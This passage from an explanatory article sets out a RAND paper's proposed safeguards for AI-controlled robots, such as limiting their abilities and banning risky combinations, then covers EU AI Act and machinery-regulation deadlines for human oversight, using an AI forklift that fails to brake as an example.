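Vermeer and colleagues propose several protections that don't rely on a tired person noticing a problem in time. The first, a computer security principle called least functionality, is to give a machine only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never needs to grasp anything shouldn't have an arm, and one that does simple work shouldn't have a computer powerful enough to run an advanced AI.

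The RAND paper suggests security standards under which robots would accept wireless commands only from authorised sources, and software updates only while parked and plugged in at an approved charging station. A fleet following them would be slower to update than Waymo's cars are now. The standards would stop an outsider from altering a robot mid-job, but a bad update from the robot's own maker would still reach it at the next charge.

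The strongest measures are bans on particular combinations of abilities. The paper's examples include armed civilian robots with general-purpose AI. They also include fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk. Governments could also keep artificial general intelligence out of the software that controls mobile robots and use narrower programs to steer them. They would still have to decide whether to allow a more general AI in the planning software that chooses the robots' jobs.

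Besides the economic cost, Vermeer and colleagues see practical obstacles to bans. Governments and companies would have to agree that a ban was necessary. Inspectors might struggle to check so many robots. Even a law-abiding manufacturer could design a machine that met the wording of a ban but not its purpose, and the contract's definition of "fully automated" shows how easily that could happen.

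Specialised machines have an advantage over the other safeguards because companies often want them anyway. Most of Amazon's million robots can't pick up a book, and no law required that limit. If general-purpose robots become cheap, companies will have a commercial reason to buy them instead, which would weaken this protection.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Lawmakers amended the act in 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in late July that the changes were in force. They kept the oversight duty for the act's list of high-risk uses but gave companies 16 more months to comply (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

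That list includes AI used in critical infrastructure and employment (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). A later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The machinery regulation, with its rules on supervisors and safe stopping, starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties begin for the listed high-risk uses |
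| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties begin for AI in products under other EU safety laws |

Machinery is now an exception to the last of these, because the 2026 amendments removed it from the part of the AI Act that applies directly, according to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery regulation instead. For up to 19 months, new warehouse robots and cranes will have to meet the machinery rules but not the additional AI safeguards. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't replace legal protections.

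One example is a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver is in the seat but gets no warning, and afterwards has no record showing whether the fault was in the sensors or the training data. A record would at least let a safety inspector start to find out why the truck didn't stop and whether others like it would also fail to brake.
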